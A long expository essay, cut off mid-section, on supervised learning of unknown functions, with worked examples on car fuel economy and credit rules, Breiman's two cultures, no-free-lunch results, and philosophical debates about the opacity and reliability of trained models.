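# Machine learning models of unknown relationships: whether they can be explained after training and whether they represent the world

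## Learning a function from examples

Machine learning is a set of methods for getting a computer to predict or classify from examples, without a programmer writing the rule that connects the input to the answer. For example, a bank has records of past borrowers and knows who repaid, and a hospital has scans and knows which patients turned out to have cancer. In both cases the input is clearly related to the answer, but nobody can write the relationship down. A training procedure therefore searches for a function that comes close to reproducing the recorded answers, and the bank or hospital applies that function to new people. These functions often predict very well, but their makers often cannot say how a function arrives at a prediction, or whether anything inside it corresponds to a borrower's circumstances or a patient's disease.

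The most common arrangement is supervised learning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes an algorithm that takes in a large collection of input–output pairs and produces a model that predicts the output for inputs outside the collection. Abu-Mostafa's lecture slides for a Caltech course illustrate this with the example of a bank. The unknown target function is the ideal formula for approving credit. A learning algorithm uses the historical records of customers to pick one formula from a set of candidates, and the bank uses that formula in place of the ideal one.

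Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, supply a convenient set of letters. The target function is f. The learned model, which training selects to approximate f, is h. An explanation, meaning a simpler description that someone derives from h after training, is g. (Abu-Mostafa's slides use g for the learned model, so the letters need some care.)

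### Seven cars and a line

Google's teaching module *Linear regression* includes an example small enough to check by hand, in which a model predicts a car's fuel economy, in miles per gallon (mpg), from its weight. The first two columns below are the data, and the other two show how Google's finished model performs on that data.

| Pounds (thousands) | Actual mpg | Predicted mpg | Squared error |
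|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 | 24 | 23.1 | 0.81 |
| 3.43 | 16 | 18.2 | 4.94 |
| 3.44 | 18 | 18.2 | 0.03 |
| 3.50 | 18 | 17.9 | 0.01 |
| 3.69 | 15 | 17.0 | 4.10 |
| 4.34 | 15 | 14.0 | 0.93 |
| 4.42 | 14 | 13.7 | 0.11 |

The candidates are all the straight lines h(x) = b + wx, where x is the car's weight in thousands of pounds. Each choice of b and w gives one candidate. Training chooses these two numbers, which are called the model's parameters. Usually b is called the bias and w the weight, which in machine learning means a multiplier and here does not refer to the weight of the car.

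To choose among the lines, the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong each one is, called the loss. In Google's example, the line predicts 23.1 mpg for the lightest car, which gets 24, so the squared error is 0.81. Averaged over all seven cars, the squared error is 1.56, compared with 9.84 for a flat line that predicts the average, about 17.1 mpg, for every car. People choose the loss, and their choice affects the result. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, so a line that minimises squared error tilts towards unusual cars much more than one that minimises the plain distance.

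Training is the search for the parameters with the lowest loss. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from some b and w, works out which small change to each would reduce the loss, makes the change, and repeats. In Google's demonstration the line is still at a poor angle around the 400th step and has settled by about the 1,000th. The result for the seven cars is

h(x) = 34 − 4.6x

which gives a 4,000-pound car 15.6 mpg. (Google has rounded. The exact minimum is near b = 33.6 and w = −4.57, with an average squared error of 1.47.)

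Weight alone does not determine fuel economy in this example, since the cars of 3,430 and 3,440 pounds got 16 and 18 mpg. Either f has other inputs too, such as the engine and the gearing, or weight is the only input and f is at best the average mpg of cars at each weight, with individual cars scattered around it. In either case, f may not be a straight line. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, says the fundamental assumption behind using neural networks is that f is in the set of candidates, and adds that nobody can know in advance whether this is true of a particular set. The assumption fails for the straight line, which predicts −2.8 mpg at 8,000 pounds.

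### Neural networks

A neural network provides a far larger set of candidate functions than the straight lines. Its basic unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results together with a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear step. One common step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

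A very small network for the cars, with its parameters set by hand, has two units in the first layer:

- unit 1 = max(0, 4 − x)
- unit 2 = max(0, x − 4)
- output = 15 + 5 × (unit 1) − 2 × (unit 2)

For the car of 4,420 pounds, unit 1 gives 0 and unit 2 gives 0.42, so the output is 15 − 0.84, or about 14.2 mpg. The car's actual mileage was 14 mpg. The network's graph is a line with a bend, steep below 4,000 pounds and shallow above. The network has seven parameters (a weight and a bias in each of the first two units, then two weights and a bias in the output). Its average squared error on the seven cars is 1.05, which is lower than the straight line's.

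With more units, the graph can bend in more places. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez stresses that one can work out the effect of each input separately in a linear model, but in a nonlinear model the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 5), raising x₁ from 1 to 2 doesn't change its output when x₂ is 1, but adds 1 when x₂ is 5. A large network stacks millions or billions of such dependencies. Training works as it does for the line, with back-propagation efficiently calculating how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. Anyone with access to the trained network can look up every weight, as Duede points out, but can rarely tell from the weights what the network is doing.

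### Testing and distribution shift

A network with enough units could fit all seven points exactly, for a loss of zero. It would then predict that a car gains 2 mpg when its weight rises from 3,430 to 3,440 pounds, which is absurd. A low loss on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that h predicts well, so practitioners hold out some examples from training, called the test set, to test h.

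The seven cars match models of 1970 in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Auto MPG* (1993), a set of 398 cars with their fuel consumption in city driving. Six more cars of that year can serve as a rough test. The line predicts 13.97 mpg for the Chevrolet Impala, which weighed 4,354 pounds and got 14, but it predicts 17.4 for a 3,609-pound Plymouth that also got 14. Over these two and four others (a Ford Torino, a Dodge Challenger, an AMC Ambassador and a Plymouth Fury), the line's average squared error is 3.56, more than twice the figure for the training cars. The small network's bent line has an error of 2.48 on the same six cars. Six cars are too few for a firm conclusion, and all of these are American cars with eight cylinders. The usual practice, as Lipton describes it, is to split the available examples at random into a training part and a test part.

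The random split is what gives a test its meaning. Call the population that the training examples come from P, the training distribution. What the modeller would like to know is the risk of h, its average loss over the whole of P:

R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) from P

Here L is the loss, y the true output, and E the average over P. Nobody can compute the risk directly, but a random sample from P gives an estimate of it. A good score on the sample is evidence that the model will do well on further cases from P, but not on cases from elsewhere. Lipton imagines a collection of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels every orange object a basketball would do very well on test images from that collection, but it would mislabel an actual orange as a basketball.

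A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The car data give an example. KEEL's *Auto MPG (8 variables) data set*, a slightly smaller copy of the same records, covers model years 1970 to 1982 and weights from 1,613 to 5,140 pounds. EPA (2026), the environmental regulator of the United States, puts the average new vehicle of model year 2024 at 27.2 mpg. On Google's line, a car with that mileage would weigh about 1,480 pounds, less than any car in the old records, but EPA's *Highlights Automotive Trends Report* states that average weight has generally risen in recent years. The comparison is loose, since the old figures come from a city driving cycle and EPA's are estimates of real-world economy. Still, the line is clearly no guide to a modern car, even one whose weight is well inside the old range. The relationship between input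 and output can change even when the inputs look familiar.

Oh and Jin describe neural networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays and predicted well on held-out data. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks relied partly on traces of the source, such as the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. At new hospitals, where those traces no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks' performance fell by about half.

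Using a model can also cause the shift. Lipton discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Presumably these patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics might get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the prediction would stop being true.

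### What there is to explain

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want different things. Some want to know why h gave a particular output. For the 4,000-pound car, the answer is that 34 − 4.6 × 4 = 15.6. Others want to know how h works over all its inputs. For the line, that means knowing the equation, but for a large network such an understanding is much harder to get. Páez distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining the entire model, and notes that researchers have built different methods for each.

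Or the person may want to know why the phenomenon behaves as it does, such as why heavier cars use more fuel. The line doesn't explain this, even though it has no hidden parts. Its slope links 100 extra pounds with a loss of 0.46 mpg, which is about 3% for a 4,000-pound car. Yet adding 100 pounds to a present-day car lowers its fuel economy by only about 1%. The slope compares different cars, and the heavy cars of 1970 also differed from the light ones in other ways, such as having bigger engines. A person can understand h completely and still be wrong about what would happen if a given car became heavier. People could make the same mistake with the pneumonia model. It does give asthmatics a lower score, but a doctor who took this to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be badly misled.

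There are two broad ways to explain h. One is to build an inherently interpretable model, which people can read directly. Under Lipton's strictest version of this idea, a person must be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, and the line easily meets that standard. The other is to produce a post hoc explanation after training, without changing the model. For the small network, this might be g(x) = 35 − 5x, or in words, "each extra thousand pounds lowers fuel economy by 5 mpg".

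For cars under 4,000 pounds, g matches the network exactly, but for a car of 5,000 pounds it gives 10 mpg where the network gives 13. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model computes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test, in which a person who has the explanation should predict the model's outputs on similar inputs better than a person who lacks it. An explanation can be faithful even if the model's basis for its answer is poor, a distinction that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes from an earlier definition by Camburu. For example, "It goes by the colour orange" would be a faithful explanation of the basketball classifier.

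Reliability is agreement between the model's predictions and what happens in the world. Faithfulness and reliability can each occur without the other. The equation 34 − 4.6x describes Google's line exactly, even though the line predicts poorly for the cars of 2024. A very accurate network can also come with an explanation that misdescribes it.

Three questions arise about any h learned this way. Why learn f from examples when people have other ways to find out how one thing depends on another? Can anyone explain h after training, and how would they check the explanation? Do the outputs of h, or the steps that compute them, represent anything in the world?

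## Why machine learning is used when the relationship is unknown

Abu-Mostafa argues for using machine learning when a pattern exists, nobody can describe it mathematically, and there are data on it. His example is predicting how a viewer will rate a film, a problem with a million-dollar prize for a 10% improvement. A formula could represent how much comedy and action each film has, whether Tom Cruise is in it, and how much each viewer likes these things, then add up the matches to predict a rating. But nobody has measured how much every viewer likes comedy. Machine learning instead starts with ratings that viewers have already given and adjusts the numbers for viewers and films until they reproduce those ratings.

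Sometimes people can't write f down because it is a skill they have but can't put into words. Almost anyone can recognise a table or read a handwritten digit without being able to state the procedure they follow. *A statistical perspective on data mining* gives the example of identifying a character from a 16 × 16 grid of dots, for which it is hard to formulate a comprehensible statistical model. Training examples are easy to get in such cases because people can label as many grids as needed.

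In other cases people understand each cause separately, but too many causes act together. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a 1970s project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. People knew the chemistry in outline. Sunlight turned exhaust fumes trapped near the ground into ozone. Traffic hardly varied between weekdays, so the ozone level depended on the weather of the preceding days. The records covered more than 450 meteorological variables over seven years. Breiman's team fitted large regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The project failed because the final predictor gave too many false alarms, so meeting Abu-Mostafa's conditions doesn't guarantee that learning will work.

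There may also be no theory to start from. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) uses data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. No known equation predicts the diagnosis from these activity levels. A random forest classifies by majority vote among many decision trees, each a sequence of yes–no questions. Efron trained one on half of the men, and it misclassified one of the other 51. When he repeated this with 100 different random halves, the most common number of errors was two.

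None of these reasons settles whether someone could explain h after training, which is a separate question from whether anyone could write f down beforehand.

### A known relationship that is slow to compute

People also use machine learning when they know f exactly. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) discuss a network that Rasp and colleagues built for climate modelling. A physical model of the processes already existed, but it took too much computing to run in long simulations. The team therefore trained the network on the model's recorded inputs and outputs so that it could replace the model.

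Here f is the physical model, a program that people wrote, and h is a fast copy of it. The researchers can generate as many examples as their computing time allows, and they can compare h with f on any input. But h also learns the physical model's errors about the atmosphere, and it could not handle seas more than 4 kelvin warmer than those in its training data.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman worked as a consultant for thirteen years before he joined the statistics department at Berkeley, and he thought his colleagues approached such problems the wrong way. He divided statisticians into two cultures. A data modeller assumes that the data come from a certain type of formula, such as a straight line plus random noise. The modeller then estimates the unknown numbers in the formula and draws conclusions from them. An algorithmic modeller treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for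 any function that predicts well on held-out cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture.

Breiman objected that conclusions from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. Standard tests often fail to detect a bad imitation. When he simulated a problem with seven variables and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, they did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He preferred to judge a model by its accuracy on new cases.

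One of Breiman's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model in medicine, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. The regression picked out variables 7 and 11 as important, while the forest picked out 12 and 17. Breiman then reran the regression with only variable 12, which the forest had led him to and the more readable model had missed, and the error rate fell to 15.7%.

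The evidence is weak because the two methods' results differ by about eight patients. Variables 12 and 17 are also highly correlated, so either can replace the other as a predictor, and neither is necessarily a cause of death.

In one of the four replies the journal printed, David Cox accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Existing records bear on this only indirectly, and Cox thought that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Efron replied that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but that most statistical surveys are ultimately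 done to find causes. He also warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones because researchers put less effort into tuning the old ones.

Emanuel Parzen largely supported Breiman, though he thought statistics had many more than two cultures. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, agreed with most of the article but not with the claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict. His counterexample was a scorecard, which adds up points for a borrower's characteristics. With 27 characteristics and 162 weights, it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, though he did not claim that this would happen with every data set. The view that accuracy and interpretability conflict is still common. For example, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that simpler models can capture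 only relatively simple relations.

In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about predictions under new conditions, but still held that the better a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important. They therefore disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Breiman's argument is strong when new cases resemble the old ones and people need only an accurate answer, but weaker when someone intends to change the system, because a variable can predict an outcome without affecting it.

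Later statisticians have mostly taken positions between the two. Kass, in *The Two Cultures* (2021), objects that Breiman used prediction, one component of science, to mischaracterise the whole. Efron now calls the prediction algorithms a powerful addition to statistics, but says they need substantial further development before scientists can use them routinely. In *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron* (2020), Friedman, who had collaborated with Breiman for three decades, and his co-authors Hastie and Tibshirani see more of a continuum between old and new methods.

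### Eight functions that fit the same data

An algorithmic modeller assumes less about f than a data modeller does, but still has to assume something. Suppose a bank asks each applicant whether they have a job, have savings, and have repaid a loan before. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight possible sets of answers, from 000 to 111. The target function f assigns each set a 1 (repays) or a 0 (defaults), so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that f might be.

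The bank has records of five kinds of applicant:

- 000, 001 and 010 defaulted
- 011 and 101 repaid

The five records don't include 100, 110 or 111. The answer for each of these could be 0 or 1, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 functions fit the records. Rule A predicts that people with at least two yeses will repay, which fits all five records. Rule B also fits all five but gives the opposite answer to rule A on the other three, so it turns down the applicant with a job, savings and a repaid loan. The table shows how many of the three unseen applicants each rule gets right under each of the eight functions.

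| f(100) | f(110) | f(111) | Rule A correct | Rule B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both rules get 12 out of 24, or 50%. Any other rule would get the same, because for each unseen applicant four of the eight functions give a 1 and four give a 0.

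In 1996 Wolpert proved general results of this kind, called the no-free-lunch theorems. According to *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025), they show that no learning algorithm outperforms the others across all possible learning environments if every environment is equally probable. The result depends on that last condition, which no bank believes. Suppose the bank assumes that an extra yes never turns someone who would repay into someone who would default. Then 111 must repay, since 011 does, and only three of the eight functions remain possible (the second, fourth and eighth rows). Over these three, rule A averages 78% and rule B 22%.

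Hoadley's company imposed a similar constraint, requiring its scores to fall as certain signs of delinquency rose. The assumption could be false, and the bank can't confirm it from the five records. But without some assumption that favours certain functions over others, the bank has no reason to prefer rule A.

Neural networks also have built-in assumptions, though these are harder to see. *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand* points out that a network tends to be smooth because it consists of simple components. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small filter at every position, which assumes that an edge or a corner looks the same anywhere in the picture.

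### What a network can represent

A large neural network can represent many more relationships than a straight line can. The universal approximation theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function whose inputs stay within fixed bounds. If the layer has enough units, the error can be kept below any chosen positive amount at every one of those inputs.

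The reason is easy to see with one input, where each added unit can put another bend in the graph. Ten ReLU units can approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight pieces that are never more than 0.0025 away from it.

The theorems establish that a suitable network exists. They don't show that training will find it. Whoever lays the ten pieces along the curve has to know the curve already, whereas a training procedure has only examples and may settle on poor weights. The number of units needed may also be impractically large. On the prostate data, Efron tried a deep network with 780,736 parameters, which got 7 or 8 of the 51 test cases wrong, depending on when he stopped training. Some setting of those parameters might well match the random forest, but training did not arrive at it. (By Efron's own warning, more tuning might have narrowed the gap.)

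A network large enough to represent any of the 256 functions can represent all eight that fit the records, so its flexibility doesn't help to choose among them either. The theorems also give no guarantee outside the bounds. Similarly, *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand* notes that a high-order polynomial can follow part of a planet's orbit closely but fails very quickly beyond the part it was fitted to.

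### Checking h without knowing f

To check h, people don't need a formula for f, but they do need the right answer in enough individual cases. Suppose someone draws n test cases independently from the training distribution and counts the fraction that h gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how often this test error will be far from the true error, which is the risk R(h) with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one:

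Probability(|test error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To find the margin for 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05. With n = 10,000 this gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

or about 1.4 percentage points. If a classifier gets 6% of the 10,000 test cases wrong, its true error is between 4.6% and 7.4% with 95% confidence. Neither f nor the number of parameters in h appears in the formula, so the margin is the same for a simple scorecard as for a network with billions of weights.

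The number of test cases matters a great deal. In another of Breiman's projects, a decision tree predicted from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, whether the compound contained chlorine. It was right about 95% of the time on 5,000 test compounds, which gives a margin of 1.9 points. For Efron's 51 men the margin is 19 points. (Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. An exact calculation for one error in 51 still allows a true error of about 10%.)

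The guarantee requires that the model h be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. If a team tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best one, the margin widens to 2.3 percentage points. Hoadley admitted that people in industry and academia sometimes peek at the test sample. The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases come from a different distribution than the test cases. Hoadley's company rebuilt some of its core models every 18 to 24 months because conditions change.

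This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. The bank needs an assumption to choose between rules A and B before it has seen anyone of the three missing kinds. Once it has lent to enough of them, it needs only a fair sample to check which rule was right.

### The theory-free ideal

Choosing models by their test scores raises the question of whether science still needs theories. Chris Anderson argued in *Wired* in 2008 that with enough data it doesn't. The philosophers Srećković, Berber and Filipović make a more careful claim, that machine learning involves no prior assumptions about the mechanism behind a phenomenon. The philosopher Boon agrees that no theory goes into the process, but concludes that machine learning therefore can't replace science. Andrews calls these views symptoms of a "theory-free ideal" and argues that the ideal is confused.

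Andrews's main argument is that machine learning needs assumptions beyond the observations because it is induction, drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Philosophers have recognised since Hume that induction needs such assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorems give a formal version of the point. Andrews adds that people bring in ideas about the phenomenon at every stage, when they decide what to predict, which data to collect, how to build the model, which loss to use and what counts as success.

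Andrews cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as an example of theory put to good use. Its designers gave it the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that vary together across species may well touch in the folded protein. They also gave it the known shapes of similar proteins and wrote loss terms that penalise wrong orientations and violations of the geometry of chemical bonds. Breiman's chlorine project also put theory to good use, although he championed treating the mechanism as unknown. His decision tree selected from 1,500 yes–no questions that drew on research into the marks chlorine leaves in a mass spectrum.

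For contrast, Andrews describes a popular way of analysing gene activity in single cells. Researchers compress high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional plot and look for groups of cells in it. Supporters recommend the method as free from human bias. In 2021, Chari and Pachter tested it on data with a known shape. Nobody could have inferred the shape from the plot, which also showed groupings that were not in the data.

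The argument works against Anderson, but partly because Andrews uses "theory" to mean any domain knowledge or conception of the phenomenon. Srećković and colleagues make a narrower claim, which is about mechanisms. A bank that assumes an extra yes never hurts has made the kind of assumption that the no-free-lunch theorems require, but it can't explain why people default. AlphaFold's designers built far more than that into their model. Andrews denies that induction can be more or less theoretical, but the difference between these two cases is hard to describe any other way.

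The case studies can also be interpreted in other ways. Skolnick and colleagues, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, attribute AlphaFold's success to the essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains, which means that new proteins seldom differ much from the training examples. Biologists could also compare AlphaFold's predictions with measured protein shapes. The users of the gene plots usually had no known right answers to check against, which may explain their mistakes just as well as a lack of theory does.

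## What makes a learned function opaque

People may try to check a model by looking at how it works when they have no right answers to compare its outputs with. They call neural networks opaque even though every weight can be inspected, so the opacity must come from something other than hidden weights.

Most philosophers start from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. As Buijsman and Durán quote it, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Duede takes the relevant elements to be whatever bears on whether the process supports a claim. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and can end. For example, Google's line for the seven cars stops being opaque to someone once they have read its equation. Duede also uses a stronger version,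 in which the person cannot possibly know all the relevant elements.

Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that opacity also depends on what the person wants to know. A molecular biologist studying how mutations cause a disease might find a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, since neither shows the mechanism. By contrast, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning doesn't arise from people's limitations at all.

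*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) concludes that Humphreys's definition explains only part of the opacity. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. "Each extra thousand pounds lowers fuel economy by 4.6 mpg" is such a description of Google's line. For a large network, people have the full list of weights and can record as many outputs as they like, but they usually have no description between those two levels that is short enough to reason with.

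### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know about a program:

- which algorithm it carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs (functional transparency)
- how the code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency)
- what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the data (run transparency)

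A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

In machine learning, people write the training algorithm and know how it works, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network carries out. Creel says that a person could trace how every unit in a smaller network responds to an image and so predict how the network would classify it. But the trace wouldn't show why the classification was right, or how much each unit contributed. The network therefore lacks functional transparency. Duede adds that it lacks structural transparency, because nobody can say how the weights carry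 out an algorithm that nobody has identified.

In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation down enough for a person to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel objects that for some programs this would take longer than a lifetime. At one multiplication a second, a single pass through a billion weights takes about 32 years. Even a person who finished might not understand how the steps combine to produce the result.

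### How a network learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity from what-opacity. How-opacity is ignorance of how training changes a network's function in response to data. What-opacity is ignorance of what in the data the network has learned to use.

People can reduce what-opacity without looking inside the network. Boge describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues used networks to pick out simulated collisions involving a hypothetical particle. They reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer carried any information, then measured how far performance dropped. In one version of the physics, the network could no longer distinguish the collisions, but in another it still could to some extent until the researchers also removed the information in a quantity related to the particles' angles. They knew which quantities to try because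 they had simulated the data themselves. Boge worries about discoveries for which nobody has that knowledge.

Søgaard draws a similar distinction between inference-opacity and training-opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from the training data. Søgaard takes a model that people find easy to understand, adds one typical feature of neural networks, and considers whether the model becomes opaque. He concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity, and that training on small batches causes training-opacity if the result depends on the order of the batches. He also concludes that nonlinearity, continuous values and parameters without an assigned meaning are not enough to cause either kind. He proposes, as a bold hypothesis,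 that no small model is inference-opaque.

### Four hard cases

A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than eleven days to work out one output of a linear model with a million inputs, so the model fails Lipton's strict standard of interpretability. It is also inference-opaque in Søgaard's sense, because people can follow the explanation that eight positive words in a film review outweighed four negative ones, but not one with hundreds of thousands of words on each side. A person can still find the effect of any one input by looking up its weight, which isn't possible in a nonlinear network. Søgaard is right that size alone can make a model opaque, but nonlinearity prevents people from answering questions that they could answer about a linear model of any size.

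A decision tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints (2²⁰), but each prediction passes through at most 20 questions. If a bank used such a tree, a borrower could read exactly why they were turned down, but the bank's managers could not survey the whole tree. Creel warns against calling a model transparent just because some paths through it are easy to follow.

Very small networks raise a different difficulty. Suppose two switches control the light on a staircase, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Writing 1 for up and 0 for down, both of these networks predict the light correctly in all four cases:

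| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 |
| Network B | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | unit 1 + unit 2 |

Neither network is inference-opaque, since anyone can check all four cases in a minute. The −2 in network A doesn't correspond to any wire or switch, which matters for whether the network represents the light, but people can still follow the calculation. If training had produced one of these networks, the random starting weights and the order of the examples might have affected which one. The finished weights don't record that history, so even a network this small can be training-opaque.

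A bank might keep secret a scorecard that only adds up ten numbers. Under Humphreys's definition, the scorecard is opaque to applicants but not to the bank. Creel sets secrecy aside to focus on opacity that remains a problem for skilled people with full access. Facchini and Termine count secrecy, along with lack of skill and complexity, among the causes of what they call access opacity. Publishing the scorecard would make it transparent to anyone who can add, but publishing a large network's weights would do little to help even experts understand it.

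### The reliabilist argument

If nobody can understand a network, can anyone still be justified in believing its outputs? Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that they can. His position, computational reliabilism, which he developed partly with Formanek and Jongsma, draws on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The argument has four premises:

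1. A person can be justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it, even if the person has no insight into how the system works.
2. A system is reliable if it tends to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases.
3. People can judge whether a system is reliable from evidence outside its inner workings.
4. For some opaque systems, this evidence is good.

It follows that people can be justified in believing some outputs of opaque systems.

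Durán calls the evidence in premise 3 reliability indicators. Some measure technical performance, such as error rates and comparisons with clinical records. Others concern whether experts and accepted theories shaped the system, and whether the research community has scrutinised its results. He compares such a system to a microscope, which people trust because of the optical laws behind its design, the skill of its users and the expertise of the scientific community. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because knowing the optical laws means knowing how a microscope works.

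Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough to make a model reliable. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954 (guessing scores 0.5). When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable because it had no connection to any established knowledge about crime.

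This verdict is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If the network gave true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, it would be reliable no matter how little its designers knew about crime. A better objection, which Durán raises in passing, is that the network might be less accurate on a larger and more varied set of faces.

### Cases unlike those tested

The most serious objection to reliabilism comes from distribution shift, since people know a system is reliable only for cases like those they have tested. Durán accepts that reliability can be local, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, though he also cites reports that many claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local clinicians judged best.

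It is hard to know in advance where a system stops being reliable. Someone who knew that the chest X-ray networks relied on markers in the images could have predicted their failure at new hospitals, but the test scores alone were not enough to predict it. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. A single output belongs to many ranges of cases, and the process that produced it may be reliable over some of them but not others.

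A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should test the network on the hospital's own patients, which doesn't require understanding how the network works. This works well if the hospital soon learns the right diagnoses and can tolerate some mistakes in the meantime. It works less well for rare but serious errors, a problem that Durán credits to Humphreys. If a network makes a disastrous error in one of every 10,000 cases on average, a test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such error.

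Duede is more sceptical than Durán. He says that success on held-out data typically falls short of the standard of justification in most disciplines, and that nobody has yet established other grounds for trusting an opaque network's outputs. Durán's indicators are meant to supply such grounds. They strongly support trusting a network on patients like those in a recent local test, but offer much weaker support for unfamiliar patients, where knowing what the network is using would help most.

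### What people want transparency for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether opacity is the right problem to work on. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. There may be better ways to achieve that purpose.

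One of Creel's examples supports her. Some American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, often based partly on the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will be biased. Nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code alone, because it depends on how the data came about. (Creel counts such knowledge as run transparency, so she and Krishnan may differ here mainly over words.)

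But some purposes seem to require an explanation of the model. Comparing scores can reveal differences between groups, but a defendant who wants to contest a particular score needs to know what produced it. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes raise the standard for both external validation and transparency. If so, a court or hospital cannot always make up for a lack of transparency with more validation, or the reverse.

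### Outputs as hypotheses

Duede holds that opacity does no harm when scientists treat an output as a suggestion and justify the resulting claim by other means. He relies on an old philosophical distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it.

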